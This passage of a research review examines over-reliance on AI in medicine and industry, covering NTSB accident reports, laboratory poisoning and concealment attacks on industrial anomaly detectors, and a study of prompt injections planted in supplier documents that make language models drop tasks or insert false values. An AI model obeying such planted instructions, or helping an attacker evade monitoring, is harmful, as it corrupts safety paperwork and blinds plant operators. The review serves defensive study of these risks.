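Experienced doctors may therefore lose some skill while they use detection software, but the evidence comes from one comparison without a control group. A better test would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without the software, and have both groups do some examinations unaided throughout. One plausible mechanism is that doctors who have learned to wait for the software's marks may search less thoroughly without it. In an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues, which the Norwegian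 team cites, doctors' eyes travelled less far when software was marking polyps.

### What British industry uses AI for

Colonoscopy suits such studies because clinics routinely record what each doctor finds. In industry, regulators are still finding out where companies use AI. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, describe 247 cases from 14 sectors. Most of these researchers work in the science division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

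Colleagues across the HSE contributed cases they knew of. An anonymous online survey, circulated mainly on LinkedIn between August and November 2024, added 150 more. The researchers discarded 47 entries, including duplicates, wishes for future systems and complaints about AI, then used a language model to sort the remaining descriptions.

| Area | Share of cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting risk assessments, finding patterns in accident reports |
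| Control of plant and equipment | 21.0% | Driverless quarry vehicles, warehouse robots, limits on fill levels |
| Monitoring of workers and sites | 16.2% | Cameras that check for protective equipment, detection of tired drivers |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | Predicting equipment failures, examining inspection images |
| Other | 33.2% | Cases that matched no description closely enough |

The sorting was correct for 84 of 100 sampled cases, and the "other" group is large enough that it could change the ranking of the remaining groups. In a finer classification, drafting safety documents was the largest category, at about a quarter of all cases. One company reported that GPT-4 wrote such documents with more than 90% accuracy. Its managers checked every document and did not use the system for high-risk operations.

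Mistakes in a safety document can go unnoticed for a long time. If a language model leaves a hazard out of a risk assessment, as Shin's models left dangers out of their scan reports, people may discover the omission only when the hazard injures someone. A manager who knows the work well enough can notice what is missing, but Chambers and colleagues worry that people who leave risk assessment to AI will lose that expertise.

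Respondents named risks that include all three ways an AI-assisted work system can fail. They feared that workers would become less vigilant and lose skills, that frequent warnings would lead people to ignore important ones, and that attackers could endanger workers by breaking into AI connected to critical equipment. They also mentioned models that fail to recognise hazards, and systems so opaque that nobody can reconstruct an accident.

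These answers are opinions about potential risks. The researchers did not collect accidents, so how often an answer came up shows how many people had thought of a danger, but is a poor guide to how often it occurs. The respondents also chose to take part, and some knew little about their own systems. In almost a quarter of the computer vision cases, they could not say what type of AI they had. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample does not represent British industry. The answers do show that companies already use AI where its errors could injure people, and that many rely on human review as a safeguard. HSE plans research for 2026/27 on how handing mental work to AI affects human performance in major-hazard industries.

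### Counting incidents

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, tried to count how often over-reliance has led to trouble. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mainly on news coverage. They had three language models classify 1,339 incidents, using their titles and descriptions, by whether each involved over-reliance. They counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models flagged.

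One of the researchers then classified 100 of the incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The researcher agreed with about 70% of the models' over-reliance labels and also found cases the models had missed. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a sample of 50 incidents that the models had labelled over-reliance and 50 that they had not, but their results fit a sample of 37 and 63, with the researcher finding over-reliance in 11 of the 63.

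Those misses matter because the database contains far more rejected incidents than accepted ones. If the same rates held across the database, about 103 of the 147 accepted incidents would be correct, and the models would have missed about 208 among the 1,192 rejected. The total would be roughly 310, about twice the published count. One person's reading of 100 cases is too little to establish the true number, but it shows how much the count depends on who or what does the labelling.

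Even a perfect classification would count only the incidents that people report. Roughly,

reported incidents = number of uses × harmful failures per use × share reported.

If use triples, each use becomes half as likely to fail, and journalists report twice as large a share of the failures, the number of reported failures triples even though the technology has become safer to use.

Coverage of AI incidents has grown. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told TIME that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny. He added that journalists cover only some incidents and that some of those never reach the database. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2025) also notes that some entries logged from August to October 2025 concern events that surfaced late. The OECD, which separately tracks AI incidents in the news, reports that these incidents have received more attention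 but fallen as a share of all AI news.

The share of incidents that involve over-reliance is a somewhat better guide than the number, because a general growth in coverage affects all kinds of incident. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this share as sustained over the decade, but it can also shift if reporters become more interested in careless users. Mistakes that leave a public trace are also overrepresented. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a group of lawyers who filed a court brief with six cases that a language model had invented. Other people read court filings and can look up the cases. Journalists will not hear about a waterworks operator who accepts too low a dose if nobody falls ill.

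### The Royal Majesty

Accident investigators study few cases, but they can reconstruct each one minute by minute. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did this in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship had no AI, but its officers, much like the operator on the third night at the waterworks, had to notice that a plausible number on a display was wrong.

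The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Less than an hour later, the cable to its GPS receiver's antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, calculating the position from the last known one and the ship's heading and speed, with no allowance for wind or current. The receiver beeped for about a second and added the letters "DR" and "SOL" to its display in small type. The displayed position kept updating as usual.

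The autopilot steered by this position, and its makers had not programmed it to detect that the receiver had changed its method. It did compare the receiver's position with its own dead reckoning, and would have raised an alarm if the two had diverged. But both calculations now used the same heading and speed, so they matched until the ship reached the shoal.

The ship drifted west at about half a knot, too slowly for anyone to notice from one hour to the next. The officers plotted its position every hour from the GPS display but did not regularly check it against a second receiver on the bridge, which used Loran-C, a system of radio stations on land. A comparison would have revealed the error.

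On the evening of 10 June, the chief officer was looking for the buoy that marks the entrance to the shipping lanes to Boston. At about the expected time and place, the radar showed an echo from a different buoy, roughly 15 miles from the right one. He could not see the buoy because of the sun's glare, but he took the echo as confirmation that the ship was on course.

The second officer took over at 8 p.m. He never saw the next buoy, but when the captain asked about it, he said he had. Lookouts reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, and later blue and white water ahead. At about 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The drift lasted more than 33 hours, from the loss of the signal to the grounding, though Lee and See put it at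 24.

Until the last evening, the officers' mistake fits what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, because they did not consult the contrary evidence available on the bridge. The second officer's mistake looks more like the strong form, because he knew he had not seen the buoy and still trusted the GPS position. The chief officer did check the display, but against an ambiguous echo that he already expected to see.

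### The collision in Tempe

Uber's self-driving division tested its cars on public roads with an operator in the driver's seat who was to watch the road and take over when necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

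The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 metres ahead. The software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

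The software determined 1.2 seconds before the impact that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second, because the developers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason and counted on the operator to act in the meantime. The car sounded an alarm and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The operator looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it.

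Volvo, which built the car, had equipped it with Volvo's own emergency braking system, but Uber's engineers had set this to switch off whenever their software was driving. In simulations Volvo ran afterwards, the system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. It was an independent safety function of the kind the invented waterworks lacks.

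### Four kinds of cause

The table sorts the NTSB's findings by misreading, lack of checking, design and management.

| | Royal Majesty | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Officers took a dead-reckoned position for a satellite one, and one buoy for another | None established |
| Lack of checking | No regular comparison with the second receiver | Operator was watching a phone |
| Design | Brief alarm and small letters when the signal was lost, autopilot that did not recognise the change | Software that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions, one-second delay, Volvo's braking switched off |
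| Management | Too little training in the automated bridge systems | One operator instead of the earlier two, little supervision of operators, no adequate assessment of risks |

In both cases, the NTSB listed the people at the controls first in its statement of probable cause. This is easy to defend for Tempe, because watching a show while responsible for a moving car is a serious lapse whatever the employer does. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. But the NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency or taken effective steps against it. Bainbridge had described the problem of long, uneventful monitoring 35 years before the collision. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, and it had removed the second person from the car a few months before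 the collision.

The distinction affects which measures would have helped. Better labels on the GPS display might have saved the Royal Majesty, because its officers checked the display every hour. A clearer display would not have helped in Tempe, where the operator was not looking and the software gave no warning until it was too late. Volvo's emergency braking would have worked there because it did not depend on the operator or that software.

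### Voyages on which nothing happened

Accident reports cover only the voyages that went wrong, so they cannot show how much skipping a check raises the risk. That also requires knowing how often officers skip it on all voyages. The officers of the Royal Majesty had probably relied on GPS alone on earlier trips that ended safely in Boston, but nobody counted those trips. Suppose that in 95% of groundings, the officers had not compared the GPS with the second receiver. If officers skip the comparison on 95% of all voyages, the risk is the same with or without it. If they skip it on only half of all voyages, the risk is 19 times as high without it.

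An investigator can solve part of this problem by showing how the accident happened. The two receivers' positions would have differed by miles, and Volvo's simulations show what its braking would have done. This is good evidence about what would have prevented a particular accident, and it needs no statistics. But a shipping company or a hospital can't use it to estimate how often the same reliance will cause harm.

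An investigation of one accident also cannot show whether people would have been safer without the automation. GPS has presumably prevented groundings that would have happened with older instruments, and human drivers also kill pedestrians at night. To compare Uber's cars with ordinary ones, researchers would need to know how far each kind had driven on similar roads and how many people each had hit. The Polish study, unlike the accident reports and the incident database, includes a period before AI was introduced, but it has no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without AI during the same months.

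A waterworks could collect this information itself by recording each recommendation, the operator's response and the result of the next hand test. Most entries would describe nights without incident. The records would show how often operators follow wrong advice without consequences. Comparing them with a few weeks of records from before the AI was installed would show whether the water was any safer when operators chose the dose alone.

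## Laboratory attacks on industrial AI

The accidents in the previous section involved no attacker. Researchers stage deliberate attacks on industrial AI in a laboratory to find out what such attacks could achieve. They take a model used for an industrial task, assume an attacker has certain powers, such as control of four sensors, and measure how much worse the model's output becomes.

The result of a laboratory attack depends largely on how many inputs the researchers let the attacker control, how many others the attacker can see, and what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker who can rewrite every reading, for example, can hide almost anything. Researchers call an attack "white box" if the attacker knows the model's inner workings and "black box" if not.

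According to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026), most of this research concerns detectors, which learn the normal pattern of plant data and raise an alarm when readings deviate from it. A fooled detector raises no alarm during an attack, and an operator can easily misread the silence as an all-clear. Less research covers models that recommend actions, like the dosing model at the invented waterworks.

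Many of the studies use data from SWaT, a small water treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for research. It treats five gallons a minute and has 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). Its operators recorded seven days of normal operation, then four days in which they carried out 36 attacks.

### Attack records in the training data

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested what happens when a detector's training data, meant to show only normal operation, also include abnormal operation. This could happen if an intruder edits the archive or an engineer mislabels part of it.

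The researchers trained 11 detectors on SWaT data and corrupted the training records in three ways. They added attack records chosen at random, added the attack records closest to the average normal state, or added random noise to some of the normal records. The number of added or altered records was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of normal training records.

They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of attack records that the detector catches):

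F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the scores with clean training data and the largest loss under any of the 12 combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What it checks | F1, clean data | Attack records missed, clean data | Largest loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | How well it can reconstruct 30 successive records | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
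| Local outlier factor | How crowded the record's neighbourhood is | 0.88 | 14% | 0.66 |
| Angle-based detector | Angles to nearby records | 0.87 | 20% | 0.67 |
| Autoencoder | How well it can reconstruct one record | 0.87 | 20% | 0.30 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest training record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.65 |
| One-class SVM | Whether the record lies inside a learned boundary | 0.81 | 29% | 0.07 |
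| Principal components | How well a few combined variables describe the record | 0.81 | 31% | 0.05 |
| Histogram | How unusual each variable is on its own | 0.77 | 34% | 0.01 |
| Cluster-based detector | Distance from groups of similar records | 0.75 | 39% | 0.18 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate the record | 0.73 | 42% | 0.00 |
| Robust covariance | Distance from the centre of the data | 0.73 | 32% | 0.13 |

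Small amounts of corruption caused much of the drop in performance. Adding random attack records equal to 1% of the normal ones cut the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.88 to 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.85 to about 0.34. A detector that compares a new record with its closest neighbours will accept an attack if the training data contain similar attack records. A detector that summarises all the data at once hardly changes when 1% of the records are wrong. The isolation forest was stable, with no drop in its score, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean data. Ozbek and colleagues favour the SVM and principal components as a compromise.

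The way the researchers divided the data probably exaggerates the losses. For ten of the detectors they split the records at random, so one second of an attack could go into the corrupted training data and the next second into the test. This simulates an attacker who knows almost exactly what the later attack will look like and can plant copies of it in advance. Someone planning an attack might manage this, but accidentally mislabelled data would rarely include copies of the next attack.

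Other choices favoured the defender. The researchers reset each detector's alarm threshold using clean data with correctly labelled attacks, which few plants have. An attacker could also corrupt this data, as in an experiment cited in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). The random noise had little effect, but the researchers tried only one strength. A deliberate attacker would be more likely to shift readings in one direction, like the intruder who makes past storms look as if they needed little chlorine.

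Some detectors keep learning while the plant runs, because equipment and raw materials change. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) points out that this retraining gives an attacker a chance to corrupt the model. The attacker may only need to influence the incoming readings, without access to the archived data.

### Why false readings have to agree

Evasion leaves the training alone and changes the readings that a finished model receives. In a plant, physical laws limit which false readings are believable. For a tank with straight sides,

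rise in level per hour = (inflow − outflow) / floor area.

Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, an inflow of 30 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 20, so its level rises by one metre an hour. An intruder who wants it to overflow unnoticed could freeze the displayed level at 2.0 metres, but after six minutes the level calculated from the flow meters would be 2.1. The intruder could also falsify the outflow reading, but that water flows into the next tank, which has its own sensors.

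*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem at SWaT, where a frozen water-level reading still sets off an alarm because it does not fit the others.

The link is weaker at the invented waterworks. On the third night, a dose of 2.0 and a false residual of 0.9 imply a chlorine demand of 1.1, down from the usual 1.5. A detector could flag the sudden drop, but demand changes with the river, so the drop is physically possible.

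### How much control an attacker needs

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) measured how the results of concealment attacks change with the attacker's powers. Their detector learns to reconstruct normal readings and raises an alarm when the reconstruction error stays high. They tested it on data from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 variables, and WADI, a small physical water network with 82.

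Attackers could hide an attack by replaying old readings from a normal day, which was the simplest method, or by calculating false readings that were consistent with each other. The table shows the detector's recall, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Attacker's powers | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replays all sensors | 0 | 0.07 |
| Replays the sensors of one controller | 0.36 | 0.64 |
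| Calculates readings for all sensors, knows the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Calculates readings for all sensors, does not know the detector | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Calculates readings for one controller's sensors, knows the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| The same, but does not know the detector | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| The same, and cannot see the other sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

At WADI, an attacker who knew the detector did almost as well by manipulating one controller's sensors as by manipulating all the sensors. Access to one controller's sensors was much less useful to an attacker who did not know the detector. Altering 4 of the 82 sensors was enough to reduce the detector's recall to 0.12.

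When Erba and colleagues varied the number of replayed sensors in BATADAL, partial replay raised more alarms than no concealment until it covered about 40 of the 43 sensors. But replaying only a single controller's sensors lowered detection recall in BATADAL from 0.60 to 0.36, perhaps because those sensors measure the same part of the network and their old readings still agree. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that replay works badly unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the sensors.

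Recall here is measured per record, but an operator needs only one alarm per attack. At one record a second, a 20-minute attack produces 1,200 records. If the detector flags 12% of them, the operator gets 144 warnings. But the 12% is an average across attacks, so it could also come from a few conspicuous attacks while the others go unnoticed.

The researchers also tried their method live at WADI. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when they were. The test shows that the calculations are fast enough for a running plant, but the attackers in it could alter every sensor's readings, and the researchers simulated those changes.

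#### When one reading must fool two systems

Zizzo and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the detector and an accurate model of the plant. On average, the attacker needed to falsify 2.87 of 12 sensors to hide an attack at SWaT, or 3.74 of 26 sensors and actuators when the detector also monitored on/off states. For one attack, falsifying a single flow sensor was enough.

This attacker could send false readings to the detector while the controllers still received true ones. In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), the attacker tampers with a sensor at its source, so the controller and the detector receive the same false reading. That reading has to make the controller do damage without triggering the detector. The paper argues that this attack is more practical because remote sensors are easier to reach than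 a plant's internal network. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the controller and detector also had to receive the same readings. The researchers found no effective attack, even though their attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states.

The intruder on the third night is somewhere between the two. The intruder can change the chlorine values on a server without touching the analyser, but the false values reach the model and the display together, so they have to fool both the model and the person reading the display. Erba and colleagues note that an attacker could also falsify readings on the machine that runs the detector or stores the data.

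According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, some researchers have designed attacks that keep false readings physically consistent, but nobody has measured how much a strict physical law reduces an attacker's options.

### A detector with 95% accuracy

Defenders can also use altered records to train attack detectors. In *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025) used a method designed for images to change the SWaT readings that most influence a model's output. They trained three detectors on normal data and 112,480 altered attack records, and report 95% accuracy on real attack data not used in training.

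That figure is not very informative, because 88% of the test records were normal. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 88% accurate, and one of the three, a random forest, did this and missed all 53,900 attack records. The best detector caught 34,060 of them, or 63%, with no false alarms. This would be useful in a plant, but the result doesn't show that the detector would recognise a new attack, because the researchers had made the training samples by altering the same attack records that they used for testing.

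Mustafa and colleagues also claim that the altered records greatly reduce detection, but they report results for detectors trained on those records, not for ordinary detectors. Their work is therefore better evidence about training detectors than about evading them. Their method also does not enforce consistency among levels, flows and pump states, so some of the records may describe conditions that could not occur in a real plant.

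### Instructions in supplier documents

Prompt injection only requires a company's language model to read the attacker's text, so a supplier, or someone who has tampered with a supplier's file, can attempt it without access to sensors. In Watson, Bücheler and Richards's (2026) *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, five models turned industrial documents into structured paperwork: hazard summaries, maintenance orders, quality reports, customs forms, supplier comparisons and digital product records. The models had generated the source documents from templates, and the researchers had reviewed and edited them for realism. The researchers then planted instructions either in the document or at the end of the request to the model.

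The planted instructions succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). They worked 57.0% of the time when placed in the document and 73.2% when placed in the request. A dishonest supplier controls only the document, so the 57.0% rate is more relevant to that threat.

Both figures depend on which models the researchers chose. The success rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 83.8% for Mistral-7B, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a version of Claude Sonnet. The three most vulnerable are small models that anyone can download. Without them, the average would be 33%. The paper is also inconsistent about which version of Claude was tested, and the design it describes would produce 4,500 trials instead of 3,000.

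Success also depended on the type of instruction. Orders to ignore the original task succeeded in 47.7% of trials overall but never with Claude. Instructions to replace a true value with a false one succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task. They worked in every trial with GPT-4o and in 45% of those with Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction, which there is often good reason to accept.

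The 45% may be too high, because a program measured success by searching the output for telltale text. In one case, Claude reported that it had used the real price and that the document contained an instruction to change it to $0.01. A search for the false price could count this warning as a successful attack. In another case, however, Claude's warning about a suspicious section repeated the confidential reference number it should have kept out.

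#### Defences

Watson and colleagues did not test any defences. They suggest that a rule against extra fields in the output made it harder to break the required format, but they ran no trials without the rule for comparison. They also recommend human review and checking values against several sources.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) attributes prompt injection to a model's inability to consistently rank the authority of the texts it receives, and recommends separating trusted instructions from untrusted content. Even perfect separation would not help if a supplier states a false value as fact, because the model is supposed to copy the supplier's values.

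The same difficulty affects filters that look for forbidden requests. *PVDetector* (2026) proposes a detector for single-purpose assistants and gives the example of a factory assistant that must never start or stop equipment, even in a supposed simulation. A wrong number in a maintenance order may not break that rule, because the assistant is meant to fill in numbers.

### Why the person who signs may not notice

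Some successful injections would be obvious to anyone who read the result. The orders to ignore the task, for example, made the model print a phrase stating that the injection had worked. A false flash point on a hazard summary is harder to notice because it appears in the right field and the right unit. The person who signs the form sees that it is complete and may never open the source document containing the instruction that changed it.

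Omissions are even harder to notice. Instructions to leave something out succeeded in 78% of the trials with quality reports, and a report that omits a defect looks like a report on a good product. As with the scan reports that left out a life-threatening finding, readers have to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

Comparing every field with the source would catch most of these changes, but at 30 seconds per field, a form with 40 fields would take 20 minutes to check, and much of the time saved by the model would be lost. The comparison also fails if the supplier's document contains the false value. Only a laboratory measurement or an earlier data sheet would then expose the error.

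Watson and colleagues showed none of the outputs to people who do this work, so it is unknown how often signatories would miss these changes. A success rate of 65% refers to how often the models produced the telltale text, not how often people would sign a false document.

### From a test plant to a working one

For an attack that works by misleading an operator, the chance of harm is roughly a product of four factors, each given that the earlier steps have succeeded:

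chance of harm = access gained × model fooled × operator misled × no other protection acts.

Laboratory studies mostly estimate the second factor. They usually assume the first and leave out the last two. An attack that fools the model 90% of the time may therefore pose little danger in a plant that is hard to enter and has an independent safety function, but serious danger in a plant that lacks both protections.

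Even the second factor may differ in a working plant. Ozbek, Zizzo and Mustafa all used SWaT data, so their results are not independent evidence about plants in general. Simulated data can be less realistic still. The 2019 study of lightweight detectors notes that in BATADAL, a tank that should have overflowed returns to its usual cycle as soon as the attack ends. Many SWaT readings also drifted between the training and attack periods, while almost none did in BATADAL. A detector in a real plant has to tolerate such drift, which may make attacks easier to hide, but drift also makes it harder to predict which false readings will go undetected.

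The same study also acknowledges that researchers who work only with recorded data can calculate a reading that a detector would accept, but cannot find out how the plant would have responded to it.

The assumption that an attacker has inside access is more reasonable for some attacks than for others. Sensor attacks require access to the plant's network or instruments, and the most successful ones also require a copy of the detector. An attack through a supplier's document needs no break-in, because the company accepts the document itself. On the other hand, laboratory results can understate the danger, because researchers test only the attacks they think of. Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise their corrupted records against any detector, and *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that alters the arrival times of data but none of the values.

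### Operators who see falsified information

No published experiment appears to have given plant operators manipulated output from an industrial AI and had them decide what to do. The closest study used falsified displays without AI. Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019), in *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, put two licensed operators in a full-scale control room simulator. In four scenarios, valves that should have been closed let coolant escape while manipulated indicators showed normal values. Two other scenarios had the same kinds of fault but true readings.

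The reactor core had enough cooling every time. The operators noticed that some indicators did not match their actions, and once joked that it could be a cyberattack. But they do not deserve all the credit for the cooling, because the plant's automatic protection sometimes acted before they did, as Adams (2019) reports in slides with the same title.

The study tested only one team of two, so it cannot show how operators in general would respond. The pair also saw the true readings first, while they were still learning the simulator, and later switched from diagnosing faults to following written procedures, which they said was their normal job. An attacker might therefore do more harm by leading operators to the wrong procedure than by hiding a fault, and Adams planned to study this next. An attacker could do this directly through an AI that recommends procedures.

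Experiments in other fields have included both a manipulated AI and a person, but they differ from control-room work. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, altered mammograms caused a diagnostic model to misclassify 69.1% of the cases it had first classified correctly. Five radiologists looking for altered images spotted between 29% and 71% of them. Unlike doctors in ordinary practice, they knew that some images might be fake, and finding fakes is a different task from making a diagnosis with the AI's advice.

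*Learning to Lie* (2025) comes closer to an adviser that turns hostile. An AI assistant helped 25 teams for ten rounds and then worked against them for the next 15. Scores fell below the projection from the honest rounds, but the drop was statistically significant for only one of the two attack methods. Other experiments have given professional programmers a corrupted coding assistant (*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, 2023) and 15 untrained people a compromised security chatbot (*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, 2025). *When AI Persuades* (2026) pairs wrong answers with persuasive explanations, but it measures success by trust, which does not show what people would have done.

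Researchers could use simulators to study how operators respond to attacks. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 airline pilots flew simulated flights with attacks on their warning and landing systems. For each attack, at least 90% said they would respond the same way in a real aircraft. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that organisations should test human review like any other security control, including under time pressure and when the AI controls what evidence reviewers see.

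For the waterworks, such a test would need three groups of operators. The first would get correct advice and correct readings, the second would get false advice that the display contradicts, and the third would get false advice and a display falsified to match it. Comparing the second and third groups would show how much protection an accurate display gives, and the number of hand tests in the third group would show whether operators check anything besides the display.

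## Recorded intrusions into industrial control systems

Most of the laboratory attacks begin with the attacker already inside the plant's network. Official advisories on real intrusions describe how outsiders get in. In the 2023 and 2026 cases, the intruders mostly found controllers that anyone could reach over the internet. These programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are small industrial computers that read sensors and switch pumps and valves according to a stored program. Someone who can rewrite the program can change what the equipment does and what the operator learns about it.

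### Normal readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, infected controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges, which damaged some of them. Meanwhile, it replayed readings it had recorded during normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. Researchers discovered the replay by analyzing the code. The damage is less certain, since outsiders had to estimate it from the number of centrifuges the plant removed.

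Any monitoring software that relied on the same readings, with or without AI, would also have received a recording of normal operation. But unlike the intruders of 2023, Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant and a way into a network with no internet connection.

### Aliquippa and the factory passwords

In late November 2023, intruders compromised equipment at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa in Pennsylvania, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. They targeted a controller with a built-in operator display, made by the Israeli company Unitronics. WaterISAC, which water utilities use to share warnings, linked the case to similar ones in several states.

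CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), a joint advisory updated in December 2024, attributes attacks on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) to CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The group compromised at least 75 devices, including at least 34 in the US water sector. All were connected to the internet and had either the factory password or no password.

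The intruders replaced the control program with one that had no inputs or outputs, so the device could no longer do its job. They renamed devices and changed software versions to keep engineers from reconnecting. They covered the screen with a political message, which prevented operators from reading anything else on it.

An operator would almost certainly notice such an attack, but AI software connected to the controller might not detect it, depending on what it does when readings stop. If the software at the invented waterworks fills gaps with the last known value, the dosing model will keep receiving a chlorine residual of 0.5 and recommending a dose of 2.0. The GPS receiver on the Royal Majesty likewise kept producing plausible positions after it lost its signal.

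According to CISA and its partners, CyberAv3ngers also made several false claims of attacks on infrastructure in Israel, so an attacker's own announcement is poor evidence of an intrusion.

### Altered controllers and displays in 2026

The intrusions that US agencies described in 2026 were harder to notice. The FBI's joint advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) appeared in April, and seven agencies issued an expanded version on 22 July. The agencies attribute the intrusions to an Iran-affiliated group that has disrupted controllers in US water, energy and local government organisations since at least March.

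The intruders connected from rented servers, using the programming software that manufacturers supply to maintenance engineers. The agencies first reported such connections to Rockwell Automation controllers and in July added Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers. The intruders copied the project file, which contains a controller's program and settings, then altered or deleted parts of the program. They also manipulated the data on operator displays.

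At one US organisation, the FBI found a project file that kept the logic the rest of the process needed but overrode the instructions that maintained safe operating limits. Equipment altered this way can appear to work normally until it needs those limits. The agencies also found that the intruders' changes had disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning the operators.

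A disabled alarm stays silent whether or not there is a fault. If an intruder switches off the detector in the earlier example, the chance that there is a fault when it is silent rises from 1 in 98,000 to the underlying rate of 1 in 1,000. The real risk is even higher, because someone who disables an alarm may be about to cause a fault.

Automatic shutdowns are vulnerable in the same way. A shutdown programmed into the controller that runs the process is not an independent safety function, because one intruder can disable both the shutdown and the process control. Even a separate safety controller may not be independent if an intruder can reprogram it over the network. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), issued in August by the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, includes safety controllers among the models that attackers were targeting.

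It is less clear how much harm the altered programs and displays did. In their advisory, the FBI and its partners report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases, but they name no victims and describe no operator who made a harmful decision because of a false display. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* correctly notes that the advisory documents no catastrophic physical failure.

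An article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contains a stronger warning: "Operators see normal displays. No alerts fire". The agencies report altered displays and disabled alarms, but not that the displays looked normal while something was going wrong, which would make the cases much more like Stuxnet.

It is also uncertain how long the group had been active. The FBI lists seven internet addresses that the group used from January 2025, more than a year before the disruptions the agencies describe. These dates do not show when it entered any particular plant.

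### Water utilities in July 2026

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers targeted the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to The Hacker News (2026). Three days later, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a public notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). By then, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents.

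The attackers reached two models of Rockwell controller over the internet, changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords. Utilities could no longer monitor the connected equipment and in some cases could not control it. Reported effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes.

The table combines local and state officials' accounts of what happened in their own systems, as reported by The Hacker News and in Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

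| Place | Effect on equipment | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|
| Braham, Minnesota | Treatment plant went offline | City asked residents to minimise water use |
| Plymouth, Minnesota | Communication problems at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations | Staff kept the system running manually |
| South St. Paul, Minnesota | Automated controls affected | Service continued |
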